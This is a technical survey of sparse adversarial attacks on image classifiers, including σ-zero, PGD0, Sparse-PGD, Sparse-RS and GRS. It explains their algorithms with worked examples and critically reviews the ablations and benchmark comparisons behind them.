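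While η is close to 1, the attack jumps between perturbations and relies on storing the best one. Its steps become smaller as η falls. Suppose that late in a run η = 0.05, τ = 0.31 and δ = (0.7, 0.33, 0). The model misclassifies the input, so the smooth count alone determines the step, which changes δ to (0.695, 0.28, 0). The threshold then sets the second entry to zero, and the model still misclassifies the input with δ = (0.695, 0, 0).

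Cinà and colleagues show the same progression in three stages on an ImageNet picture of a frog. In the first stage, the perturbation changes 2,813 values and the network still predicts a frog. In the second, it changes 1,381 values and the network predicts a chameleon. In the third, it changes only 52 values and the network still predicts a chameleon.

### No guarantee of the smallest count

If any attempt succeeds, the algorithm returns a valid attack, so the number of input components it changes is an upper bound on the true minimum. The algorithm gives no measure of how close this bound is to the minimum, and Cinà and colleagues give no convergence theorem. The thresholding rule, the update of τ and the step schedule are all heuristics.

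Thresholding removes small changes regardless of how much they contribute to the error. A pixel with a value of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so a threshold of 0.3 removes that increase even if the margin depends on it more than on any other change. The pixel can enter the support through an increase only after τ has fallen to 0.1, so a threshold fixed at 0.3 would always exclude that increase.

The two pixels with identical effects that can trap ATOS can trap σ-zero too. It also starts from δ = 0 and uses no randomness, so if the pixels have the same original value, their changes stay equal. The threshold then keeps both or removes both, and the attack cannot find the solution with one changed pixel. Exact ties are unlikely in a photograph, but the example shows that σ-zero is not guaranteed to find an optimal solution.

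### Which components matter

Cinà and colleagues removed parts of σ-zero in turn and attacked two CIFAR-10 models. Their table calls the models C10 and C5, but these labels appear to be wrong. With every component in place, the medians are 32 and 20 and the success rates within 50 features are 73.02% and 82.92%. These are exactly the results for C3 and C4 in the main comparison, where C10 and C5 have medians of 13 and 5. The version Cinà and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has the same labels. Here are the results with the labels corrected:

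| Gradient normalised | Threshold | C3 median | C3 within 50 | C4 median | C4 within 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Adaptive | 32 | 73.0% | 20 | 82.9% |
| Yes | Fixed | 32 | 71.7% | 21 | 79.8% |
| No | Adaptive | 65 | 39.8% | 46 | 52.8% |
| No | Fixed | 505 | 13.2% | 144 | 32.8% |
| No | None | 3,004 | 13.0% | 3,064 | 23.8% |
| Yes | None | 3,070 | 13.0% | 3,068 | 23.8% |

Without a threshold, the success rates within 50 features, 13.0% and 23.8%, come entirely from images that the models misclassified before the attack.

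Adapting the threshold matters much less than having one. With normalised gradients, fixing τ leaves the median on C3 at 32 and raises it on C4 by one. Adaptation is important only without normalisation, where it reduces the median on C3 from 505 to 65. Judging by the update rule, this is because the smooth count barely moves entries of 0.3 or more when the gradient isn't normalised, so after a success only a rising threshold can remove them. If the threshold is also fixed, the attack can hardly improve on its first success.

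Every row of this experiment includes the smooth count, so the experiment can't show how much the differentiable approximation contributes, although Cinà and colleagues present it as one of their two main ideas. An attack without it could still work, because τ would still rise after each success and remove the smallest entries. The row with an adaptive threshold and no normalisation comes closest to testing this, since the smooth count has little effect on surviving entries there. Its median of 65 on C3 is twice that of the full attack. But normalisation also changes the steps that search for an error, so the smooth count may not account for the whole difference. A direct test would remove the smooth count, or replace it with the l1 norm, and leave everything else unchanged.

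### Sensitivity to the settings

The initial threshold τ₀, like the approximation constant σ, has little effect over a wide range. Cinà and colleagues varied τ₀ from 0 to 0.5 on 1,000 images, keeping σ at its default. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model C10, the success rate rose from 72.5% to 74.5% within 24 features and from 92.7% to 95.5% within 50. The median number of features changed stayed at 12 or 13. On I1, a normally trained ImageNet model, the success rate within 24 features stayed between 82.9% and 83.4%.

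This stability isn't surprising in a long run. η averages about one half over a full cosine schedule, so the individual changes to τ add up to about 5 over 1,000 steps. The starting value has little influence when the threshold can move that far. Over 100 steps the changes add up to only 0.5, so the starting value might matter more.

The third setting, t, determines how fast the threshold moves. On C3 and C4, results remained similar for values up to 0.1, ten times the default. But with a very large value, such as t = 1, a single early success would raise τ from 0.3 to about 1.3. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the next threshold step would erase the whole perturbation.

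### Comparison with other minimum-norm attacks

Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero and competing attacks for 1,000 steps on 18 models: two for MNIST, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. They used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images. They kept the same settings for σ-zero on every model and used the default settings for the other attacks. All medians are in features. For the boundary attack, the table shows the version that starts from an already misclassified image. M2, C1, C3, C4 and I4 are adversarially trained, while C5 and I1 are not.

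| Model | FMN median | FMN time | Boundary median | Boundary time | σ-zero median | σ-zero time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 (MNIST) | 24 | 0.22 s | 89 | 0.71 s | 9 | 0.31 s |
| C1 (CIFAR-10) | 26 | 0.59 s | 16 | 4.68 s | 11 | 0.73 s |
| C3 (CIFAR-10) | 52 | 0.24 s | 34 | 5.28 s | 32 | 0.43 s |
| C4 (CIFAR-10) | 34 | 0.35 s | 22 | 3.03 s | 20 | 0.42 s |
| C5 (CIFAR-10) | 7 | 0.60 s | 7 | 4.57 s | 5 | 0.74 s |
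| I1 (ImageNet) | 12 | 0.73 s | 7 | 232 s | 5 | 1.18 s |
| I4 (ImageNet) | 58 | 4.28 s | 31 | 178 s | 23 | 5.72 s |

On the ten CIFAR-10 models, the median number of features σ-zero changed was on average about half of FMN's, and σ-zero took slightly more time per image. Its median was about a fifth lower than the boundary attack's on average, but only two features lower on C3 and C4. On I1, the boundary attack took around 200 times as long as σ-zero. Both made about 2,000 queries to the network there, counting forward and backward passes, so the extra time must come from the rest of the attack and its implementation. Without a misclassified starting image, the boundary attack often stopped early. On C1 it then succeeded on only 14.7% of images, including about 10% that the model already misclassified.

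The comparison also included VFGA, a 2021 attack by Césaire and colleagues that adds random noise to selected inputs. It was about as accurate as FMN on several models. On ImageNet it needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory at the batch size used for the other attacks, while σ-zero needed 0.8 to 3.2 GB.

Two ImageNet models, I5 and I6, provide little evidence about median perturbation size. Every attack had a median of zero on them, so at least half of the images were misclassified before any attack. But Cinà and colleagues list clean accuracies of 55.6% and 64.0% for these models. For I6, the gap is too large to be explained by random sampling of 1,000 images, so the images may have been selected or prepared differently. σ-zero still had the highest success rate on both models when attacks could change at most 24 features.

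### How much of the lead comes from tuning

The FMN and σ-zero experiments both include a CIFAR-10 model trained by Carmon and colleagues in 2019. Cinà and colleagues call it C1 and report a median of 26 for FMN with default settings and 11 for σ-zero. On the same model, Pintor and colleagues had obtained 17 for FMN with one tuned setting for all images, and 11 when they kept the best of 12 runs for each image. They used only 1,000 test images, so small differences mean little. Even so, tuning seems to account for much of the gap between the attacks on this model. σ-zero still has a practical advantage, because one run with default settings reached the median that FMN needed 12 runs per image to reach.

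Automatic tuning could make the comparison fairer. *HO-FMN* (2024) searches for good FMN settings automatically, but its formulation covers only l1, l2 and linf, not l0.

σ-zero's lead also narrows with fewer steps. When Cinà and colleagues allowed only 100 steps, the boundary attack changed fewer features than σ-zero, by median, on five of the ten CIFAR-10 models (C2, C3, C4, C7 and C10). On C3, the medians were 37 for the boundary attack and 43 for σ-zero. σ-zero still found an adversarial image in every case, whereas FMN succeeded on only 43.9% of images on C3.

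Comparing the attacks at equal numbers of steps is misleading, though, because the boundary attack's steps take longer. On C3, its 100 steps took 0.40 seconds per image and gave a median of 37, while σ-zero completed 1,000 steps in 0.43 seconds and reached 32. On the ImageNet model I3, the boundary attack took 24 seconds for 100 steps and reached a median of 20, while σ-zero reached 13 in under 3 seconds. For a fixed computing time, σ-zero therefore does better on these models, at least with the implementations that Cinà and colleagues used.

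### AttackBench and its independence

Papers that introduce attacks often use different models, settings and numbers of queries in their comparisons. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under common rules on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Their software counts each model's forward and backward passes and stops the attack when it reaches the query limit. It then takes the best adversarial image found, even if the attack's own code would have returned the last one. They found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results.

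AttackBench scores an attack over all budgets at once. For each budget, it plots the model's robust accuracy, which falls as the attacker may change more. A strong attack makes the curve fall quickly and leaves a small area A under it. For reference, the benchmark builds an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. Let A* be the area under the curve of this reference, ρ the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the reference reduces robust accuracy to zero. The score, called local optimality, is

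(ρε₀ − A)/(ρε₀ − A*).

With ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 100 features, ρε₀ is 90. If A* is 20, an attack with A = 35 scores 55/70, or about 0.79. An attack that always matches the reference scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. The final ranking uses each attack's average score over the models.

An attack can score 1 without finding the true minimum, because the reference contains only solutions that the tested attacks found, and they may all have missed a sparser one. The reference can also change when someone submits a better attack, which lowers the scores of older attacks.

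In the σ-zero paper, Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero clearly outperformed every competing l0 implementation in AttackBench, on nine models that their own experiments had not covered, and came very close to the reference. This extends the evidence to more models under stricter rules, but the benchmark isn't independent of the attack, because Antonio Emanuele Cinà, Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio co-wrote both the σ-zero and AttackBench papers. Pintor and Biggio also developed FMN, so they had no obvious reason to make that rival look weak. AttackBench's code is public, so researchers outside the group can repeat the ranking.

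## Choosing pixels with a relaxed mask under a fixed budget

Unlike σ-zero and the other minimum-norm attacks, a fixed-budget attack gains nothing by changing fewer than k pixels. It can therefore always keep k pixels in the support and optimise only which pixels to change and their new colours.

The drawback of fixing the budget k is that the attack must be run separately for each value. Croce and Hein, for example, ran their attack, PGD0, for each of ten values of k.

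### PGD0 and whole pixels

PGD0 alternates a gradient step with a projection onto the images that differ from the original in at most k pixels:

x′ ← P_k(x′ + η∇L/‖∇L‖₁),

where x′ is the current image and η is the step size. The projection P_k ranks pixels by gain, meaning the squared distance saved by keeping the clipped colour, and restores all but the top k.

The gain adds up all three channels, so several moderate changes can outweigh one large change. Suppose k = 1 and the provisional changes, all within the box, are (0.5, 0, 0) for one pixel and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) for another. Their gains are 0.25 and 0.27, so the projection keeps the second pixel.

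With small steps, such an attack gets stuck, because a new pixel must change more in one step than older pixels have changed over many. In practice, the steps are very large. Zhong and Liu set η to 120000/255, or about 471, when they tested PGD0. Dividing the gradient by its l1 norm makes the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, these values average 1/3072, so the average colour value moves by about 0.15. A colour value with ten times the average gradient moves by 1.5, which is enough to leave the box from any starting point.

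Large steps also change how the projection ranks pixels. If a is a channel's provisional change and δ′ its clipped change, the channel contributes a² − (a − δ′)² = δ′(2a − δ′) to the gain. When a is much larger than δ′, this is roughly 2aδ′. For a pixel that has not yet changed, a is proportional to the gradient, so the projection ranks the pixel by its gradient times how far its colour can change before it is clipped. New pixels can then enter the support easily, but the attack relies on the gradient to estimate the effect of a full colour change, and these estimates are least reliable for changes that large. The projection also resets the pixels it leaves out to their original colours.

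PGD0, run with 20 iterations and ten random restarts, was the strongest attack that Croce and Hein tested on MNIST for budgets of four or more pixels. On CIFAR-10, it came close to their much slower black-box attack. It did worse on larger images. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it succeeded on 39.3% of images with a budget of 100 pixels, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for the black-box attack.

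### Separating colours from positions

A different approach writes the perturbation as a product,

δ = p ⊙ m.

The magnitudes p contain a colour change for every pixel. The mask m has one entry per pixel, 1 if the pixel may change and 0 if it may not. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, with the same mask entry applied to all three channels of a pixel. Because the mask determines which pixels may change, the magnitudes only have to respect the box, and the attacker can update them with the sign steps of an linf attack. A pixel outside the mask keeps its colour change, which takes effect as soon as the pixel enters the mask. The mask is still hard to optimise because its entries can only be 0 or 1.

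Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, relax the mask by letting each entry take any value from 0 to 1, provided that the entries add up to at most k. They count features, so their mask has a separate entry for each colour value. They can also limit the size of each change to ε. Both allowed sets are convex, and the attack searches them with the Frank-Wolfe method. In an untargeted attack, each iteration has three parts:

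1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to p and m.
2. Find the best point of each set according to the gradient alone. For p, this sets every entry to ε or −ε, depending on the sign of its gradient. For m, it sets the k entries with the largest positive gradients to 1 and the others to 0.
3. Move p and m part of the way towards these points.

In iteration t, the move covers at most 1/√(t + 1) of the distance, and the attack halves this share until the loss improves. By iteration 99, a feature entering the mask for the first time gets a mask value of at most 0.1, so early choices are hard to reverse.

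The relaxed mask can also contain more than k nonzero entries. With k = 2, suppose the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the best point is (0, 0, 1, 1). Moving halfway to that point gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which still sums to 2 but changes four features. The algorithm published by Imtiaz and colleagues has no step that rounds the mask.

This may help to explain a surprising result on CIFAR-10, where they report that changing one colour value fooled a normally trained network on 91.2% of images. The one-pixel attack, which could change all three values of a pixel, succeeded on at most 35.2% of correctly classified test images. Zhong and Liu obtained much weaker results for SAIF. When it could change ten whole pixels, a different normally trained network classified 31.8% of images correctly. With 20 pixels, SAIF also left higher robust accuracy than PGD0 on all ten models they tested that had been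 trained against linf, l2 or l1 attacks. Separating colours from positions is therefore not enough to make a strong attack.

### How Sparse-PGD updates the mask

Zhong and Liu keep the product p ⊙ m but give each pixel a real-valued score s_i. The k pixels with the highest scores form the mask. Unlike SAIF's mask, this one is always binary, so the attack never exceeds its budget. The scores can change gradually even though the mask changes abruptly.

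Sparse-PGD starts with random magnitudes and random scores, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute G, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, at the current perturbation p ⊙ m.
2. Move each entry of p by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the box.
3. Add a step of length β to the scores, in the direction of their estimated gradient.
4. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the rest.
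5. Stop if the network errs. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, draw new random scores.

The score gradient has to be an estimate because rounding has the same defect as the count of changed pixels. A small change in the scores usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Zhong and Liu therefore ignore the rounding in the backward pass and differentiate the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s) instead. (This σ is unrelated to the constant in σ-zero.) The estimated gradient for pixel i is

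σ′(s_i) · Σ_c G_ic p_ic,

where the sum runs over the pixel's colour channels. It is positive when the stored colour change should raise the loss, according to the gradient. The formula also applies to pixels outside the mask, so their scores can build up over several iterations before they enter.

The sigmoid always increases with the score, so it does not change which pixels rank highest. It affects the attack only through its slope, which is 0.25 at a score of 0 and about 0.018 at a score of 4 or −4, so scores far from zero change slowly. The attack skips the update if the whole score gradient has a norm below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

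The default α is 0.25, a quarter of the intensity range. The default β is 0.25 times the square root of the number of pixels, which is 8 for a CIFAR-10 image. A step of this length, spread over 1,024 scores, changes each by about 0.25 (root mean square).

### One update on four pixels

For a grey image with four pixels and a budget of k = 2, α is 0.25 and β is 0.25 × √4 = 0.5.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
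|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original intensity | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Stored change p | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Score s | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Mask m | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss gradient G | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Score gradient | 0.039 | −0.014 | 0.073 | −0.075 |
| New score | 1.17 | 0.34 | 0.62 | −0.83 |
| New mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The current perturbation is (0.4, −0.3, 0, 0). The second pixel is darker than in the original, but according to the gradient, brightening it would raise the loss, so its score falls. The third pixel's stored change has the sign that raises the loss and its gradient is large, so its score rises enough to replace the second pixel in the mask.

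The fourth pixel shows a weakness of this rule. Darkening it should raise the loss, but its stored change would brighten it, so its score falls. Darkening it completely would add about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the loss, as estimated from the gradient, which is more than the first pixel's maximum of 0.25. The attack can use the fourth pixel only after correcting its stored colour.

### Two ways to update the colours

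The exact gradient of the loss with respect to p is G ⊙ m. Zhong and Liu call this the sparse gradient, and they call the variant that uses it the projected variant. The gradient is zero for every pixel outside the mask, so using it changes only the colours of the current k pixels. In the example, the new magnitudes are (0.5, −0.05, 0.2, 0.4), with the first entry clipped at the limit of the box.

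The unprojected variant replaces the mask with the sigmoids of the scores and uses G ⊙ σ(s). The sigmoids are all positive and the attack uses only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves in the direction of its loss gradient. The new magnitudes are (0.5, −0.05, 0.45, 0.15). The third pixel now enters the mask with a change of 0.45 instead of 0.2, and the fourth pixel's stored change has moved towards the correct sign. If the gradient stays the same, the next step takes it from 0.15 to −0.10, and its score then starts to rise.

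The projected variant exploits the current support by improving only the colours that affect the loss now. The fourth pixel keeps its wrong colour until its gradient changes sign or a restart gives it a high enough random score to enter the mask. The unprojected variant explores by preparing colours for pixels that may enter the mask later. But it computes those colours from gradients measured while each pixel still has its original colour, so the stored colours are unreliable where these gradients are misleading.

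Neither variant is always stronger. With a budget of 20 pixels, Zhong and Liu found that the projected variant was stronger on all four CIFAR-10 models trained against linf attacks, reducing robust accuracy to between 9.0% and 9.9%, compared with 14.6% to 15.8% for the unprojected variant. The unprojected variant was stronger on three of four models trained against l2 attacks, by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and weaker on the fourth by 3.4 points.

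Running both variants gains little over running the better one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports combined results for 13 combinations of CIFAR-10 model and budget. Running both lowered accuracy under attack by at most 1.4 percentage points more than the better variant alone, and by at most 0.5 points more on the five linf-trained models. The main benefit of running both is that the evaluator doesn't need to know beforehand which variant suits a model.

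### Which parts of Sparse-PGD matter

Zhong and Liu built the projected variant up from PGD0 one component at a time. They used a CIFAR-10 model trained against l1 attacks and a budget of 20 pixels:

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate magnitudes and mask added | 58.0% |
| Continuous scores added | 33.9% |
| Random redrawing of stalled scores added | 18.1% |

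Separating p from m made the attack weaker at first, which fits SAIF's poor results. Adding the continuous scores then lowered robust accuracy by 24.1 points, and redrawing them lowered it by another 15.8. However, this baseline is weaker than PGD0 as normally used. In the main comparison, PGD0 had five restarts and also ran targeted attacks on nine wrong classes, which left the same model with 37.1% robust accuracy. The full Sparse-PGD attack still halves that figure.

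The experiment covers only one model and one variant. Because each row builds on the previous one, the results don't show how much restarts would help without continuous scores. Restarts might also help less with the unprojected variant, which corrects the colours of pixels even while they are outside the mask.

On this model, the settings matter much less than the components. Robust accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 19.6% when Zhong and Liu varied α from 1/16 to 1, and between 18.1% and 21.0% when they varied β over the corresponding range. Redrawing the scores after one to ten unchanged iterations gave 18.1% to 18.5%. With the default of three, a 10,000-iteration run could redraw the scores about 2,500 times. On a model where the mask often stalls, Sparse-PGD therefore amounts to many short searches from random supports.

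Sparse-PGD also keeps every new perturbation, even if the loss has fallen. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* points out that the attack therefore cannot reject a bad step when the gradient is misleading.

### Patches, rows and other shapes

The same method can choose groups of pixels instead of single ones. For square patches, Zhong and Liu replace the pixel mask with a mask v that has one entry for each position where a patch fits. A CIFAR-10 image has 30 × 30 = 900 positions for a 3 × 3 patch. A transposed convolution turns the chosen positions into a pixel mask by placing a copy of the patch shape at each one and adding up the copies. Clipping the sum at 1 keeps the mask from exceeding 1 where patches overlap.

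For example, a row of five pixels has three positions for a patch of length three. Choosing the first two gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 2, 1, 0), which clipping turns into (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The backward pass ignores the clipping and computes the gradient for each position with an ordinary convolution, which adds up the gradients of all the pixels in the patch. The rest of Sparse-PGD stays the same, except that it scores positions instead of pixels.

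The shape can be a row, a column, a star or a letter, and a one-pixel shape gives the original attack. The budget now limits the number of shapes. Finding the minimum number of shapes that covers a set of pixels is difficult in general, so the attack counts the positions it has chosen. This count can be higher than the minimum when shapes overlap, but never lower, so the perturbation stays within the budget. In simulations with fewer than five 3 by 3 patches, the minimum averaged more than 95% of the count.

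Structured attacks are much more sensitive to their settings than single-pixel attacks. Zhong and Liu made both step sizes 20 times smaller for structured attacks and restarted only after 50 unchanged iterations. With a 5 by 5 patch, this left 26.7% robust accuracy on a model trained with Sparse-PGD. Raising α alone back to 0.25 left 58.1%, and restarting after three unchanged iterations left 36.1%. In these results the larger restart tolerance worked better, although they write that structured attacks need a smaller one.

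Changing a single row of pixels reduced the accuracy of a normally trained CIFAR-10 model from 93.9% to 1.0%. Zhong and Liu also limited the size of each change to make "adversarial watermarks". A watermark shaped like the letter A, covering about 3.5% of an image and changing no value by more than 8/255, reduced a normally trained model's accuracy to 3.8% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

### Sparse-AutoAttack

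Evaluators often combine several attacks and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, does this for linf and l2 budgets. Sparse-AutoAttack does it for l0 budgets. It has three members:

1. Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient
2. Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient
3. Sparse-RS, a black-box random search over pixels and colours

Each member has up to 10,000 iterations per image. They run in this order as a cascade, so each attack receives only the images that the previous ones failed to break, which saves time without changing the result. Zhong and Liu left out AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes, momentum and special loss function because these did not help under an l0 budget. Targeted versions of Sparse-PGD also did worse than untargeted ones given the same total number of gradient computations.

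If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, each Sparse-PGD run uses the equivalent of up to 30,000 forward passes, and Sparse-RS uses up to 10,000. The whole ensemble therefore uses up to 70,000 per image, although most images need far fewer when the model is vulnerable.

Zhong and Liu say that their attack maximises the cross-entropy, but according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, Sparse-PGD's evaluation script switches to lowering the margin once the margin falls below 0.5. The choice may matter little, since replacing this loss with plain cross-entropy made no significant difference to an early version of that paper's own attack.

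In that paper's tests on a CIFAR-10 model trained against linf attacks, the unprojected variant left 15.7% of images correctly classified with a budget of 20 pixels. Adding the projected variant reduced this to 9.2%, and then adding Sparse-RS reduced it to 6.3%.

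## Random search that checks every change, and how the attacks rank

Sparse-RS, the third member of Sparse-AutoAttack, uses no gradients, yet it succeeds on some images where both variants of Sparse-PGD fail. It replaces some of the changed pixels at random, runs the network on the result, and keeps the new pixels only if the loss improves. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *Sparse-RS* that this suits sparse attacks because a random search only has to generate perturbations that fit the budget, which is easy. It therefore doesn't matter that the allowed set isn't convex or that the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient.

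### Random swaps and extreme colours

With a budget of k pixels, Sparse-RS first picks k pixels at random and sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 1, also at random. Each pixel thus gets one of eight extreme colours, such as black, white or pure red. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Restore a random selection of the changed pixels to their original colours.
2. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
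3. Run the network on the new image. Keep the swap if the loss has improved, and undo it otherwise.

In an untargeted attack, the loss is normally the margin, and the search stops when the margin becomes negative. The number of pixels per swap falls during the run, much like the step size of a gradient attack. On robust models, Sparse-AutoAttack starts by swapping 80% of the changed pixels at each step, or 16 out of 20, and swaps only one or two late in the run.

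Every candidate uses the whole budget and gives the changed pixels only extreme colours, because Croce and colleagues reason that larger changes should cause an error sooner. A pixel's best colour can still lie between the extremes, as with the earlier grey pixel, which lowered the margin most when it brightened by a third. But the restriction makes the search far smaller, because a colour pixel has only eight extreme colours out of about 16.8 million.

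Sparse-RS can count features instead of pixels by treating a colour image as a grey one with three times as many pixels. In the CIFAR-10 results of Croce and colleagues, the attack was much weaker when it could change 24 features rather than 24 pixels. On a model trained against l2 attacks, it raised the error rate to 85.7% with 24 pixels but only to 63.4% with 24 features. On a model trained against l1 attacks, the figures were 81.0% and 38.3%.

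### Early wins and slow starts

Sparse-RS did better than the white-box attacks of its time. On two normally trained ImageNet networks, it raised the error rate to 98.2% and 95.8% with a budget of 50 pixels and 10,000 queries. PGD0, which uses the gradient, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. The earlier black-box attack by Croce and Hein reached 82.0% and 72.0%, even with 60 times as many queries. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS raised the first network's error rate to 100%, with a median of 25 queries.

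Its lead was smaller when the limit on changes was counted in features. With a limit of 50 features, it raised the error rate to 92.8% and 88.8% on the same two networks, compared with 89.6% and 87.2% for PDPGD. The comparison predates σ-zero and Sparse-PGD.

But a blind search needs many attempts. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS became much weaker with fewer than about 100 iterations, and that Sparse-PGD was much stronger than Sparse-RS on most models below about 1,000. Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 iterations. When they used it in training with 20 iterations per update, it was too weak to produce a usefully robust model.

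### Why it pays to reject bad swaps

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a 2026 preprint, describes every attack with a pixel budget as a search that combines a method for proposing the next set of pixels and colours with a rule for whether to accept it. Sparse-PGD proposes with the gradient and accepts everything, while Sparse-RS proposes at random and accepts only improvements.

A simplified example shows how much checking each change can matter. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are helpful: changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount, while changing the other pixels has no effect. The attacker can change 20 pixels, and the network misclassifies the image once 10 of the changed pixels are helpful ones.

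If the gradient carries no information about which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every step just examines one arbitrary set of 20 pixels after another. On average, such a set contains about one helpful pixel. The chance that 10 given pixels are all helpful is at most (50/1024)^10, and there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 pixels out of 20. The chance of success at each step is therefore at most

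184,756 × (50/1024)^10 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−8,

or about once in 7 × 10^7 steps.

Now suppose the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. It then accepts a swap exactly when it replaces an unhelpful pixel with a helpful one. If the current set contains j helpful pixels, the probability of this is

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1004.

At the start (j = 0), this is about 5%, so the first improvement takes 20 steps on average. The tenth takes about 45, because fewer unhelpful pixels remain in the set and fewer helpful ones remain outside it. All ten together take about 300 steps.

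The second attack has no more information than the first, but it keeps every helpful pixel it finds. The example exaggerates the difference for real attacks, because the gradient is informative on most models, and it also assumes that pixels act independently. On real networks, the measured effect of a swap was close to the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and removing the other, with a correlation of at least 0.95. This supports the assumption for single swaps, but a greedy search can still get stuck when several pixels lower the margin only if they are changed together.

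### How GRS chooses a swap

The preprint's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), accepts swaps greedily, as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to propose them. An unchanged pixel's add score is the largest drop in the margin that the gradient predicts for a change within the box. A changed pixel's drop score estimates how much its current change, v_j, is lowering the margin. This score is −⟨g_j, v_j⟩, where g_j is the margin's gradient at that pixel.

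GRS rescales each group of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws pixels to add with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the rescaled score and T is the temperature. It draws pixels to remove in the same way, but reverses the sign of the score to favour the least useful ones. A high temperature makes the draw nearly uniform, while a low one concentrates it on the top of the ranking. GRS uses T = 4 for adding and T = 1 for removing.

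The four-pixel image from the Sparse-PGD example can also illustrate GRS. Its first two pixels have changed by 0.4 and −0.3, and the margin's gradient is the negative of the loss gradient in that example.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original intensity | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Current change | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin gradient | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| Drop score | 0.2 | −0.06 | | |
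| Add score | | | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance that GRS removes it | 12% | 88% | | |
| Chance that GRS adds it | | | 62% | 38% |

The second pixel has a negative drop score because, according to the gradient, its change is raising the margin. GRS will probably remove it and turn the third pixel white. If it draws the fourth pixel instead, it turns that pixel black at once, whereas Sparse-PGD first had to correct a stored colour with the wrong sign. Either way, GRS runs the network on the new image and keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen.

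### Five rules and the measurements behind them

The GRS paper tests how far an attack can trust the gradient by stopping a test search before its 100th and 1,000th steps and comparing predicted changes in the margin with true ones. The tests cover five ImageNet models and twelve CIFAR-10 models. Nine of the CIFAR-10 models come from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and were adversarially trained against linf or l2 attacks. One was trained normally. Zhong and Liu trained the other two, sAT and sTRADES, against Sparse-PGD. The figures below come from just before step 1,000.

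The most important rule is to use the true loss to decide whether to keep a swap. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on the nine RobustBench models and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet. When GRS accepted every candidate instead, the share of images it failed to break rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 tests and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on the five ImageNet models.

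On one model trained against linf attacks, GRS failed to break 4.6% of images when it checked every change and 26.1% when it accepted every change. The better variant of Sparse-PGD, which also accepts every step, failed on 9.4%. Sparse-PGD accumulates its pixel scores over many steps and redraws them when it stalls, which evidently makes up for much of the missing check. The GRS test therefore doesn't measure how much Sparse-PGD loses by accepting every step.

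The second rule is to follow the add ranking only loosely, because on ImageNet the pixels with the highest add scores were often bad choices. On one robust network, the gradient predicted that adding a pixel from the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but doing so raised it by 0.053. GRS left 13.0% and 11.0% of images unbroken on two ImageNet models with T = 1 for adding, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% with T = 4.

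A loose ranking also limits the damage when the gradient is wrong. If a pixel has rescaled score z, sampling at temperature T picks it exp(z/T)/Z times as often as uniform sampling does, where Z is the average of exp(z/T) over all pixels. Let μ be the average rescaled score of the pixels that would lower the margin. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the attack picks these pixels at least exp(μ/T)/Z times as often as uniform sampling does.

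If the scores follow a normal distribution, Z equals exp(1/(2T²)). If the useful pixels also score one standard deviation below average (μ = −1), the attack finds them at least 75% as often as a uniform search at T = 4, but this guarantee falls to 22% at T = 1. ImageNet scores are far from normally distributed, however, because a few pixels have enormous values. At T = 2 on the three robust convolutional networks, the draw effectively chose between about two pixels out of 50,126. Even T = 4 concentrated the draw too much on these networks, and tempered draws produced acceptable swaps 20% to 55% less often than uniform draws that coloured new pixels in the same way.

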